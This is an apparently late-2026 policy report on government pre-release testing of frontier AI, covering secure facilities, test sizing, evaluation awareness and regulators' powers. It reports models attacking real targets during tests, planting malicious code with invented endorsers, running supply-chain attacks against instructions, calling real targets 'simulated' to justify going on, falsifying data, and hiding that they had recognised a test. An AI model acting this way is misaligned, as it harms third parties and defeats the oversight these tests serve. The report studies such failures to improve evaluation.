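The SL5 Task Force, the group behind the SL5 draft, started work in March 2025. It has more than 50 participants, including AI developers, chip companies and data center operators, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The group wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. Its March 2026 draft covers only measures that take years to arrange, such as construction and chip design. The draft doesn't yet set a figure for the limit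 on outgoing data, and it leaves open whether suitable accelerators will be available in time.

Official standards were at an earlier stage. The White House's 2025 AI strategy called for security standards for sensitive AI data centers, but in June 2026 the American Security Project noted that none had appeared. A month later, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) came out as a first draft for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency that houses CAISI. According to a law firm's summary, *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), the draft analyzes threats and proposes basic protections. For a workshop that July, NIST (2026) scheduled separate talks on the SL5 draft, a RAND standard for SL3 and a CAISI framework, so several standards were still being developed at the same time.

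RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) is much more optimistic. It describes an SL5 building with one-way links and strictly separated systems, and argues that one could be built today with proven technology. This conflicts less with the 2024 verdict than it seems to, because the new design has a narrower purpose. The building would run finished models on fixed software, with limited connections and few people inside. It wouldn't train models or serve the general public.

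A testing site could probably use this design with some changes. Testers constantly write new tasks, but those can run in the outer network, so the inner zone would need new software only when a new model arrives. RAND recommends detailed design and prototypes as the next step, so its claim isn't yet based on experience with a finished building.

Until an isolated facility exists, a government could use a less secure site and keep each model there only briefly. If a site has a 2% chance of losing a model in a year, a three-week stay carries a risk of about 0.12%. That would reassure the developer of one model more than it would the government, because a busy site would nearly always hold some company's weights.

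### How many accelerators a testing site needs

The Federation of American Scientists credits its estimate of 128 to 512 GPUs to "other researchers", who had hypothesized about a "Trusted AI Verification and Evaluation Cluster". The Federation doesn't name these researchers in its text or show how they got the number. The estimate could still be right, but it is worth checking against the long tests agents now go through.

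The hacking test ExploitGym, for example, has 898 tasks. If a model gets five attempts at each task, that makes 4,490 runs. If each run takes ten hours, a cluster of 128 accelerators running 416 agents at a time would need 11 rounds, or 110 hours. Testers usually want to try several setups, with different prompts and tools.

| Test | 128 accelerators | 512 accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-hour tasks, one setup | about 5 days | about 30 hours |
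| Ten-hour tasks, four setups | about 18 days | about 5 days |
| 100-hour tasks, four setups | about 6 months | about 6 or 7 weeks |

The estimate is therefore still high enough for ten-hour tasks if the facility tests one model at a time. Even 128 accelerators would be enough if officials can wait a few weeks. The estimate looks too low for 100-hour tasks, because finishing the last test in the table within two weeks would take about 1,850 accelerators.

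Testers could cut the six-month test to about three weeks on 128 accelerators by using a sample of 100 tasks, though the scores would be less precise. They could also stop a run early if the agent is clearly stuck, but a persistent agent may succeed after many hours of failure, so stopping early could make the model look safer than it is.

Retraining all of a trillion-parameter model takes 14,000 GB of memory at 14 bytes per parameter, which would fill 73 of the cluster's accelerators before the testers add any data. They can often save memory by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small set of additional ones.

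The estimate covers only accelerators. If each of 416 agents attacks a mock company that has ten computers, the facility also has to run 4,160 virtual machines on ordinary servers. These servers cost much less than accelerators, but someone has to buy and maintain them.

On balance, 512 accelerators is a sensible size for a first facility, as long as the building has enough power and cooling for several times as many.

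### Where isolation breaks

Most of the failures that worry security experts involve people. The simplest is misconfiguration, which put Anthropic's tests online in 2026. RAND lists incorrect settings and extra copies of sensitive data with weaker protection among the ways to bypass a security system. Staff should check the network before each test and search regularly for forgotten copies, such as a backup made during a repair.

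Repairs bring contractors into the facility. At the failure rate of Meta's Llama 3.1 training run, a cluster of 512 accelerators would have an unexpected interruption about every four days, and some would need a technician. American law doesn't generally require background checks for people who work in AI data centers, according to the American Security Project, so a testing site has to set its own rules. It can train its own staff to replace parts, and it can shred broken drives instead of returning them to the manufacturer.

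Software updates are harder to handle because installing them and skipping them are both risky. In 2020 attackers hid malicious code in an update from the software company SolarWinds, and up to 18,000 customers installed it. But a facility that refuses all updates keeps flaws that attackers already know about. A reasonable compromise is to install updates only between tests of different models, after staff have tried them on the staging machine. An urgent fix for the software that confines the agents shouldn't wait that long, so the testers would have to pause their work to install it.

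An air gap doesn't keep out an attacker who can get help from people with access. The Stuxnet software damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant even though their control systems weren't on the internet, and it probably got in through suppliers or with an insider's help. RAND's experts broadly agreed that insiders are a major risk for AI developers too. They disagreed about how many people should have access to a model's weights, and some insisted on a few dozen at most. A small government team could stay under that limit more easily than a large company.

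The two-person rule is weaker against a deliberate plot than it looks, because a foreign intelligence service wouldn't choose employees at random. It would look for two people who work together and have debts or relatives abroad. If one employee in 100 would steal a model, the chance that two random employees both would is one in 10,000, but the chance is higher for a pair chosen this way. Changing the pairs often and without notice makes it harder to recruit two people who work together.

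Finally, people have to read what the model writes. A persuasive model might convince a tester that a restriction is a mistake, or write a useful-looking program that the tester later runs on an office computer. Testers should therefore work in pairs, see the output only as plain text, and have no authority to change the restrictions.

Testers will also remember some of what they read. In a follow-up report on protecting research secrets, RAND points out that valuable ideas can leak through conversations or a screen that someone else can see. If a model invents a new way to attack a power grid, a tester could describe it to a friend in a few sentences. Searching bags for drives won't prevent this, so the facility should let only a few cleared people read the most dangerous transcripts.

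## What isolation does to the test results

The more testers isolate a model, the less its test conditions resemble those in which people will use it. A model behind an air gap can't download a tool, look up a newly published software flaw or email a stranger. It may therefore fail at tasks it could do with an internet connection, which would lead testers to underestimate its abilities.

Isolation can also distort a model's behavior. If the websites are all copies and nobody answers its emails, the model may conclude that it is in a test. It might then behave better than usual because it expects someone to grade it, or worse because it thinks no real person can get hurt. Connecting it to the internet reduces both problems but puts outsiders at risk.

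### Underestimating what a model can do

Offline tests can still reveal a lot about a model's hacking ability. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that UK AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, the simulated network of a fictional research company, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that the institute ran every test offline. GPT-6.2 Astra still succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

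The agents started on a machine with Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with many hacking tools. When those tools weren't enough, the agents repaired them or wrote new ones, as Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes. Being unable to download a tool hinders a model less if it can write its own software.

Twelve successes in 12 runs are strong evidence about this particular network. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate were below 78%, the chance of 12 straight successes would be under 5%. UK AISI treats the results as a minimum, because a bigger budget or better software around the model might improve them.

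The results aren't a minimum for how well the models would do against real companies, though. Zero Energy had no human defenders, a Windows security feature was off, and a setup error let the models reach internal systems sooner than intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the results don't prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organization. It also noted that the mock network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. An unrealistic test can therefore make a model look either stronger or weaker than it is.

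A model's failure in an isolated test is harder to interpret. GPT-5.6 Sol might have broken in with more time or web access. UK AISI has found that an agent's measured ability changes when it is allowed to use more computing.

Testers could measure the effect of isolation directly by giving one model the same tasks twice, once offline and once with filtered internet access. UK AISI's published results don't allow this comparison because the institute tested Zero Energy only offline and used other networks for its online tests in July 2026.

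### What agents did with the internet on

UK AISI left internet access on during its July tests to learn what models could do with a human attacker's resources. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute was comparing a new simulated network with an older one. It tested seven models on the two networks in 122 runs, with the developers' hacking filters turned off. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organizations that nobody had requested.

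| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it, but the project's maintainer refused the code. UK AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only people's vigilance had prevented it.

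Nine runs out of 43 is 21%, but that isn't a reliable estimate of how often Mythos 5 does this. The runs weren't independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. In some runs, an error in the instructions also made the agent believe it couldn't solve the task within the rules. OpenAI itself points out that the instructions named the networks agents could attack but didn't explain how agents could use the internet.

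*Harvard's Schneier Praises UK AISI's Evaluation of Frontier AI's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that some critics thought the models obviously shouldn't have had open internet access after the break-in at Hugging Face. They have a good case, because the unsanctioned actions took place between 25 and 28 July, more than a week after Hugging Face announced the break-in, and UK AISI concedes that it didn't reconsider the risk quickly enough as models improved.

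But an air gap would probably have hidden the most important finding. UK AISI had never seen a model try to manipulate real people in this way, and in an offline test the model would have had nobody to manipulate unless the testers had thought to simulate someone.

### The same situation in simulation

UK AISI built a test that gives a model a difficult hacking task, shows it that earlier attempts have failed, and appears to have internet access left on by accident. Other language models simulate the response to every command, so nothing the tested model does can reach a real system.

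In these simulations, run with OpenAI's hacking filters off, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra often tried to plant malicious code in software outside the test, known as a supply-chain attack. Astra went through with one 29.2% of the time, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 6.3% of the time, and GPT-5.5 never did.

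OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published a few weeks earlier, gives a lower rate of 12% (60 attacks in 499 runs) for what appears to be the same evaluation. Neither account explains the difference, so Astra's exact rate is uncertain.

The wording of the instructions made a large difference. When UK AISI ruled out the internet more explicitly, Astra attacked in only 2 of 500 runs (0.4%). Clear instructions are therefore an easy safeguard, but a tester who used only those instructions could easily have concluded that Astra never attacks.

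The simulation was also based on something models had already done. UK AISI recognizes that it needs to find new kinds of failure too, and calls this an unsolved problem. Testers in an isolated facility can only simulate the opportunities to misbehave that they think of, so they need reports of surprising behavior from places where models are less restricted, such as developers' offices.

### When a model recognizes a test

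Astra often considered in its written reasoning that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly pointed out mistakes in the simulation. If it attacks only when it correctly believes the targets are fake, the 29.2% figure is much weaker evidence of what it would do to real ones. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's recognition that it is being tested.

Testers mostly measure whether a model recognizes that it is being tested by searching its reasoning for remarks about it. Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, found such remarks in 41.1% of Astra's samples and 27.7% of GPT-5.5's at the same level of reasoning effort. The figure was 50.6% at Astra's highest level. Apollo had only three days for its tests, and concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehavior weren't substantial evidence about its alignment in either direction.

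These percentages are probably too low, because a model can notice a test without writing that it has. OpenAI found that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and less likely to include anything incriminating.

A government testing site would also have trouble hiding its identity from the models it tests. In April 2026, UK AISI described putting an agent in a sandbox on its research platform and trying to conceal where the agent was. The agent still worked out the institute's name and the identity of a human operator.

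Suppose a model does something harmful in 2% of the runs it believes are real, but always behaves well when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes half of the tests, testers will measure a rate of 1%. If it recognizes 95% of them, they will measure 0.1%, a twentieth of the rate in runs it believes are real.

Models can also mistake the real world for a test. In Anthropic's incidents, Claude Mythos 5 kept describing the real internet as simulated. Anthropic later showed separate copies of the model the same evidence piece by piece, without the preceding context, and they were much more likely to recognize it as real. The model's interest in finishing its task apparently biased how it interpreted the evidence. A model's remark that "this is only a simulation" may therefore be an excuse, and testers shouldn't dismiss a harmful act because of it.

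For some models, realism matters less than permission. Anthropic replayed parts of the run in which Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company, changing one piece of evidence at a time:

| What Anthropic added | Replays in which the model kept accessing the company's system |
|---|---|
| nothing | about 69% |
| a record showing that the company had existed for years | about 67% |
| a notice on the system that access wasn't permitted | about 23%, almost all of it only reading |
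| a forceful message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

Opus 4.7 already believed the company was real, so more evidence of this had almost no effect. Testers of a model like this would learn more by varying what they permit it to do than by making a fake company more convincing.

### More realistic imitations

UK AISI used to adapt public hacking puzzles for its tests. According to *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025), UK AISI began building its own networks because the puzzles were too simple and unrealistic, and poorly represented the monitoring that a real attacker has to evade. Zero Energy has automatic protection on its computers, but a more realistic version would also need defenders who investigate and respond. Another AI model could play the defenders, though it might be easier or harder to fool than a person.

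Replaying real work is another way to make a test convincing. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to AI models and kept each conversation as it was up to the last step. It then had Astra take over, while another model imitated the responses of Astra's tools. To check the realism, OpenAI asked a model to pick out the original work from the imitation. The model wrongly chose the imitation 42.6% of the time, fairly close to the 50% expected from guessing.

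Astra still showed signs of suspecting a test in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's advantage over Sol in serious misbehavior hardly changed when OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model expressed such suspicions. That is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out unexpressed suspicions.

In those replays, Astra seriously misbehaved 34 times and Sol 73 times, which makes Astra look safer, but Astra looks more dangerous than Sol in UK AISI's simulations. Both results can be correct, because OpenAI replayed ordinary office work while UK AISI set up a nearly hopeless hacking task with a tempting way around it. Officials who read the results of only one of these tests could misjudge which model to worry about.

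A government could replay tasks like OpenAI's behind an air gap if the developer supplied the records, which would contain a lot of confidential code. The records would also mainly show how the developer's own engineers use AI, which could be quite different from how a hospital or a criminal would use it.

For tasks that need the web, testers can save copies of websites before disconnecting the facility. At 100 kilobytes a page, 10 million pages take up about a terabyte and fit on one drive. It is harder to predict which pages an agent will need. If the collection contains 95% of them and a task requires 20, the agent will find all 20 in only about 36% of runs, assuming that each page is equally likely to be missing. After each round, testers could add the pages that agents requested but couldn't get.

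Saved pages also can't process a login or answer a message, and they don't include anything published after they were saved. A language model can fill some of these gaps, as in UK AISI's simulation, but it needs its own accelerators and makes mistakes that the model under test may notice.

### Opening the connection in stages

Testers can loosen a model's isolation in stages instead of choosing between an air gap and the open internet for the whole evaluation. The model could start behind an air gap, where its worst behavior can't reach anyone. If it did well there, testers could give it a filtered connection to a few approved sites. The developer could then release it to a small group of customers, with monitoring, before releasing it to everyone.

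Diario TI's *Proponen evaluar agentes de IA sin convertir a terceros en parte* proposes a similar sequence for the tests themselves. Agents would begin with simulated networks and fake targets, then move to monitored environments with authorized destinations and decoy data. They would reach outside systems only in exceptional cases, with a list of permitted destinations and human approval for some actions. The proposal is sensible, but nobody has published results showing how much each stage adds.

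Official guidance is moving toward the filtered stage. In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency recommended that testers let agents connect only to approved destinations, through a monitored gateway. The guidance is voluntary, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, and also advises testers to check their monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown switches before they restart agents after an incident. UK AISI now requires a specific justification for giving agents internet access, instead of allowing it by default.

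A filter lets testers find out whether a model would misuse a connection without giving it many chances to do so. But an approved site can still have real people on it. The software platform GitHub would be an obvious choice for a coding test, and Mythos 5 tried to deceive a maintainer there. Testers could let agents download from such a site but not post to it, though they would then need a simulation to see what the agents would post.

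OpenAI introduced Astra in stages inside the company. The model had to pass alignment tests before employees could use it, and its use was then restricted for a period before it became widely available as a coding agent. Limited release can reveal problems too rare to appear in a laboratory. A harmful act that occurs once in 10,000 tasks would have only about a 1% chance of appearing in 100 test runs, but it would occur about ten times if early customers ran 100,000 tasks. Those customers bear the risk, so the developer has to be able to catch the act and stop the model quickly.

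Stages work only if someone can send the model back to an earlier one, which nobody can do once the developer has published the weights. Commercial pressure also increases with each stage, because customers start to depend on the model. Testers and developers should therefore agree beforehand on what would make them stop.

### Looking inside the model

If researchers could read a model's internal calculations, they could check whether it was treating the situation as a test, so it would matter less if its output hid this. They might also be able to check whether its explanation for its behavior was made up. This usually requires the model's weights, which an isolated facility would have.

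Anthropic researchers asked the internal research model that broke into one company's application whether it would continue if it knew for certain that its target was real. In 225 of 300 responses, the model indicated that it wouldn't attack a real target, but in 210 of those it continued anyway, usually arguing that the target was simulated. A tool that translates the model's internal activity into words detected a consistent sign of rationalization in 10 of the 210. It detected no reliable sign of rationalization in the responses where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped.

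That is a hint that the model was making excuses, but the tool found nothing consistent in the other 200 cases. Anthropic describes its evidence of this kind as weak. For now, testers can use these methods to decide which runs to examine more closely, but innocent-looking internal activity wouldn't be a good enough reason to release a model.

### What a clean result permits one to conclude

Suppose testers run a model 100 times in isolation and it never does anything harmful. If the model's true rate of harmful acts is *p*, the chance of 100 clean runs is (1 − *p*)^100. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3%, so the testers can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3%. Dividing three by the number of clean runs gives nearly the same answer.

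| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the harmful rate | Harmful acts per million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | about 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | about 0.03% | 300 |

The true rate could be far lower, or zero. But a small test can easily miss a real problem. In one of Apollo's simulated research tasks, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. At that rate, a tester who did only 100 runs would have an 84% chance of seeing no falsified data.

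The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent, which they often aren't. If testers repeat each of 10 tasks 10 times, and the model does the same thing every time it sees a given task, they have observed only 10 independent cases, and the upper bound is about 26%. Testers could lower it by adding new tasks, but not by repeating the old ones.

Above all, the bound applies only to conditions like those in the test. In UK AISI's simulation, Astra's attack rate was 12% when the instructions did not mention the internet, and stricter instructions reduced it to 0.4%. At the lower rate, 100 runs would have had about a two-in-three chance of showing no attacks. The testers could then have reported an upper bound of 3%, a quarter of the model's attack rate when the instructions did not mention the internet.

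Anthropic's testing before release had a gap of this kind. The company had never given its models a hacking exercise with no permitted solution and mixed signs of whether it was real or simulated, so it had no warning of what Mythos 5 would do in one. It has since added such an exercise and expects that other gaps remain.

A clean result in isolation is therefore a good reason to move a model to the next stage, with similar tasks and instructions and somewhat more access, but not to remove the monitoring. If the harmful act were an attack on a power grid, even a rate of 0.03% would be far too high for a model that millions of people use, and officials would need barriers that still work when the model misbehaves.

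## Who tests unreleased models for governments today

A worrying test result protects people only if someone can act on it. In late 2026, government testers in the United States and Britain could examine unreleased models because developers agreed to show them. The testers couldn't order a developer to hold back a model. The European Commission gained stronger powers in August 2026, but they apply mainly to models already on the European market.

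### CAISI's agreements

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. It had signed similar agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, and a spokesperson said those partnerships were continuing under updated memoranda, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI had a small staff and averaged about two evaluations a month after the 2024 agreements, so many of the tests were probably quick.

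Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards. Experts from other agencies join some tests through a task force called TRAINS, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments. NIST doesn't disclose where the models run, how long CAISI keeps access, or what a developer has to do after a bad result.

CAISI has no published power to delay a release, so it has to persuade developers to fix what it finds. This can work well for small problems. In 2025 CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. The flaws could have let an attacker take control of the session, and OpenAI fixed them within one working day. A developer would have much less reason to cooperate if the only remedy were to cancel the model.

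The tests are also hard for outsiders to judge. Devin Lynch, a former White House cyber official quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, argued in May that CAISI needs to publish what it is testing for. Instead, CAISI stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and by August members of Congress were asking why, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

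### A 30-day window for hacking tests

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a separate process for models with strong hacking abilities. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), agencies develop a classified test of those abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, such as power companies that want to find flaws in their own systems early. The public may have to wait longer than these partners, although JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* describes the period as 30 days before public release.

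The order rules out any mandatory license. It also sets a much shorter window than an earlier draft did. That draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

The length of the testing window (14, 30 or 90 days) determines which tests are possible. By the earlier estimates, a testing site with 128 accelerators needs about 18 days to try four setups on the ten-hour tasks in a large hacking test, which fits into 30 days but not 14. If the tasks take 100 hours each, even 512 accelerators need six or seven weeks, so only the 90-day window would be long enough. Thirty days will probably seem short as models take on longer tasks.

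A White House official said that agencies had finished the detailed framework by its August deadline (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, 2026). But the White House hadn't released it by 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026), and it was still unpublished in mid-October. A coalition from the left and right wanted it made public. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House largely left out open-source developers when it previewed the framework to others. A small developer therefore couldn't tell whether its next model would be covered.

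Some observers also question how voluntary the process is. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls it a "de facto" licensing system. TechTarget notes that nobody knows whether a company that sells to federal agencies, or wants to, can really decline. The law firm Skadden advises developers to consider allowing for the 30 days in their release schedules (*New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, 2026).

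The government has also restricted models without using this process. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that the government blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to foreign nationals earlier in 2026, which may be the same episode. So although American testers can't stop a release, other officials sometimes can, and developers have to consider that when deciding whether to cooperate.

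### The energy laboratories' nuclear tests

The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that looks after the American arsenal and oversees the weapons laboratories, handles questions about nuclear weapons. In 2024 its experts began testing, in an environment cleared for top-secret work, whether Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet would reveal dangerous nuclear information. The results are secret. Anthropic had already released the model in March 2024, so this test, the best known of an AI model's nuclear risks, wasn't a pre-deployment evaluation.

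The partners later built a filter that separates harmful questions about nuclear technology from harmless ones, such as a student's questions about reactors. In preliminary tests, it classified about 96% of questions correctly. The government experts wrote a list of warning signs that Anthropic's staff were allowed to see, so the company could run the filter on its own servers without holding the underlying secrets. This is a simple way to make some use of classified knowledge, but officials can't use it to measure how much nuclear knowledge an unfiltered model contains.

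The laboratories also lend experts to CAISI through TRAINS. How often they test unreleased models, and for how long, isn't public.

The Energy Department may have more legal leverage than other American testers. Under the secrecy rule for nuclear weapon designs described earlier, the government could ask a court to block the release of a model that can be used to get them. For about six months in 1979, the government kept a magazine from publishing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case after others published similar information. No one is known to have tried this with an AI model, and a court might well treat a model differently from an article.

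### UK AISI and its dependence on Washington

UK AISI also tests models by agreement. Its budget is about eight times CAISI's $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press comparison. Developers have let it test models with their hacking filters off, as in the July 2026 tests described earlier. The models probably run on the developers' servers, since that is how companies usually give outsiders access, but the terms aren't public. UK AISI can't delay a release. Christina Knight, a former adviser at CAISI's predecessor, described UK AISI as a research body rather than a regulator in the interview *Christina Knight on AI Safety Institutes and Testing Frontier AI Models* (Frazier, Knight and Patja, 2025).

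The US government can easily interrupt Britain's access to new models. In September 2026 the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until American officials had tested them. A senior official said the government wanted to secure its own systems first, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. Anthropic didn't give UK AISI its Claude Mythos 5.1 model. This was the second time in a month that the company had declined to submit a model, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026).

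Henry de Zoete, UK AISI's director, told a parliamentary committee that the institute still had early access to some of the most capable models and had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). It isn't clear whether UK AISI then received Mythos 5.1.

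The American request had a sensible motive, because a model that finds unknown flaws in government software is dangerous in anyone's hands until the government repairs them. But testing takes longer when the two governments take turns, and a second tester may catch what the first one misses. UK AISI saw Mythos 5 invent people to deceive a software maintainer. If both governments tested a model at the same time, Britain could do its tests within the same 30 days.

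### The European Commission's powers

Knight counted ten government bodies of this kind in 2025, and only one, the European Commission's AI Office, was a regulator. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the parts of the EU's AI Act that cover general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model to check whether it complies with the law, if the developer's documents don't show this, or to investigate a risk that could affect the whole Union. It can appoint independent experts to carry out these evaluations.

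The Commission can demand access to a model through the developer's interface or by deeper technical means, including access to the source code. This provision doesn't mention weights, so a developer could dispute a demand for a copy of them. The Commission has to give reasons and a deadline with each request. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the Commission finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model.

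These are the strongest powers any of the testers has, but the act mostly exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. The powers would therefore have been little use against the unreleased OpenAI model that attacked Hugging Face. By December 2026 the Commission had held them for only four months, and it isn't clear whether it had used them.

### Whether any government holds the weights

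Much of what an outsider would want to know about these arrangements isn't public.

| Tester | What it gets | Where the model runs | How long | Power to delay a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | often a reduced-safeguard version | not public, sometimes a classified environment | not public | none |
| NSA and partner agencies, under the June order | "access", with no further definition | not public | up to 30 days | none under the order |
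| Energy laboratories | not public for unreleased models | a top-secret environment in the best-known case | not public | none as testers |
| UK AISI | sometimes a version with hacking filters off | probably the developer's servers | not public | none |
| European Commission | interface access, or deeper access on request | depends on the request | depends on the request | can restrict or withdraw a model on the market |

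No government is publicly known to host the full weights of an unreleased frontier model. CAISI's provision for classified testing is the best evidence that a government might host them, because classified questions have to stay on classified machines. But a developer can install its model in a classified cloud run by a company such as Amazon Web Services, where officials could test it without any agency having its own copy.

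A national laboratory can run a company's model on its own hardware, as it did with OpenAI's o3 on the Venado supercomputer. However, OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025.

The rules for storing and destroying copies are just as obscure. The June order makes access subject to protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property, and against disloyal insiders, but doesn't explain any of them. There are good reasons to keep a model's location secret, but much less reason to hide how many people must approve its use, how soon testers must destroy their copies, and who checks compliance. Publishing those rules would help developers decide whether to hand over a model, and would be of very little use to a thief.

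### Embedded evaluators and the White House accord

Developers have also promised to admit more outside evaluators. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for independent evaluators to work inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to hosting them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. METR's staff have since gained access to Anthropic's systems similar to that of an employee. It isn't clear whether OpenAI had made a comparable arrangement by December.

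An embedded evaluator can see models in training and warnings that staff ignored, which a government tester usually can't. That access would have been useful at OpenAI between May and July. But companies choose their evaluators, can limit what they see and can end the arrangement, as the Associated Press notes. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a nonprofit that works on technology and civil rights, asked the agency what role is left for government testing if companies hire their own evaluators. Government testing still has a role partly because only a government can test with secret material. A government tester also doesn't depend on the company for business, though it may still need the company's permission.

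On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. They promised internal controls that monitor models during training and use, an internal team to check those controls, and an independent external auditor, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). A committee of each company's board must also review compliance. The auditors will assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, according to the accord's text as reported in Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

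The companies agreed on deadlines at a meeting on 3 December. They are to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December 2026, and put minimum standards for the controls in place by 31 January 2027. The board committees "will aim" to meet by the January date too, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

None of the accord's published commitments requires a company to give a model to the government. The accord and the CAISI agreements also have different members. Microsoft has promised CAISI early access but didn't sign the accord. Meta signed the accord but wasn't among the five developers with CAISI agreements in May. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* therefore overstates participation by including every major American developer.

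The administration has made at least one demand that appears compulsory. Its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times. The task force must also report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its creation, or by around the start of February 2027.

### Bills for mandatory testing

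Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill would create a testing program at the Energy Department and require developers of the largest models to take part. They would have to hand over code, training data and weights if the department asked. A developer that released a model without complying would pay at least $1 million a day.

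The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. That much training would take about 69 million H100-hours at the practical speed used earlier, 400 trillion operations a second, and would cost about $310 million at $4.50 an hour, so the bill would affect almost no startups. The threshold could also miss dangerous models, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. The EU presumes that a model poses a systemic risk at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the bill's threshold, which would cost about $31 million at the same price.

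The bill hadn't become law by December 2026. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will expire and the senators would have to reintroduce it. Other proposals are narrower or less developed. The Congressional Research Service lists the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, which would require evaluations before deployment but deals with discrimination, not hacking or weapons. It also lists a discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, that includes security testing of frontier models.

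In October the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed requiring companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). Disclosure isn't a test, but it could alert officials to powerful internal models that the companies never offer for testing.

### The case for voluntary access

CAISI has already done dozens of evaluations through voluntary agreements, without a law, a court case or a definition of a frontier model, and it could renegotiate those agreements within months when priorities changed. Testers also need the developer's help, because its engineers know which software makes the model perform best and which odd results are errors. A company that resents a mandatory test can obey the law without giving that help.

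Developers worry most about delay. Fist, Khan and colleagues estimate that AI models' hacking ability doubles every five months. At that rate, a rival's model would get about 15% better at hacking during a 30-day wait and about 50% better during a 90-day wait. A government backlog could make the wait much longer, and if the law required testing, the developer could not opt out.

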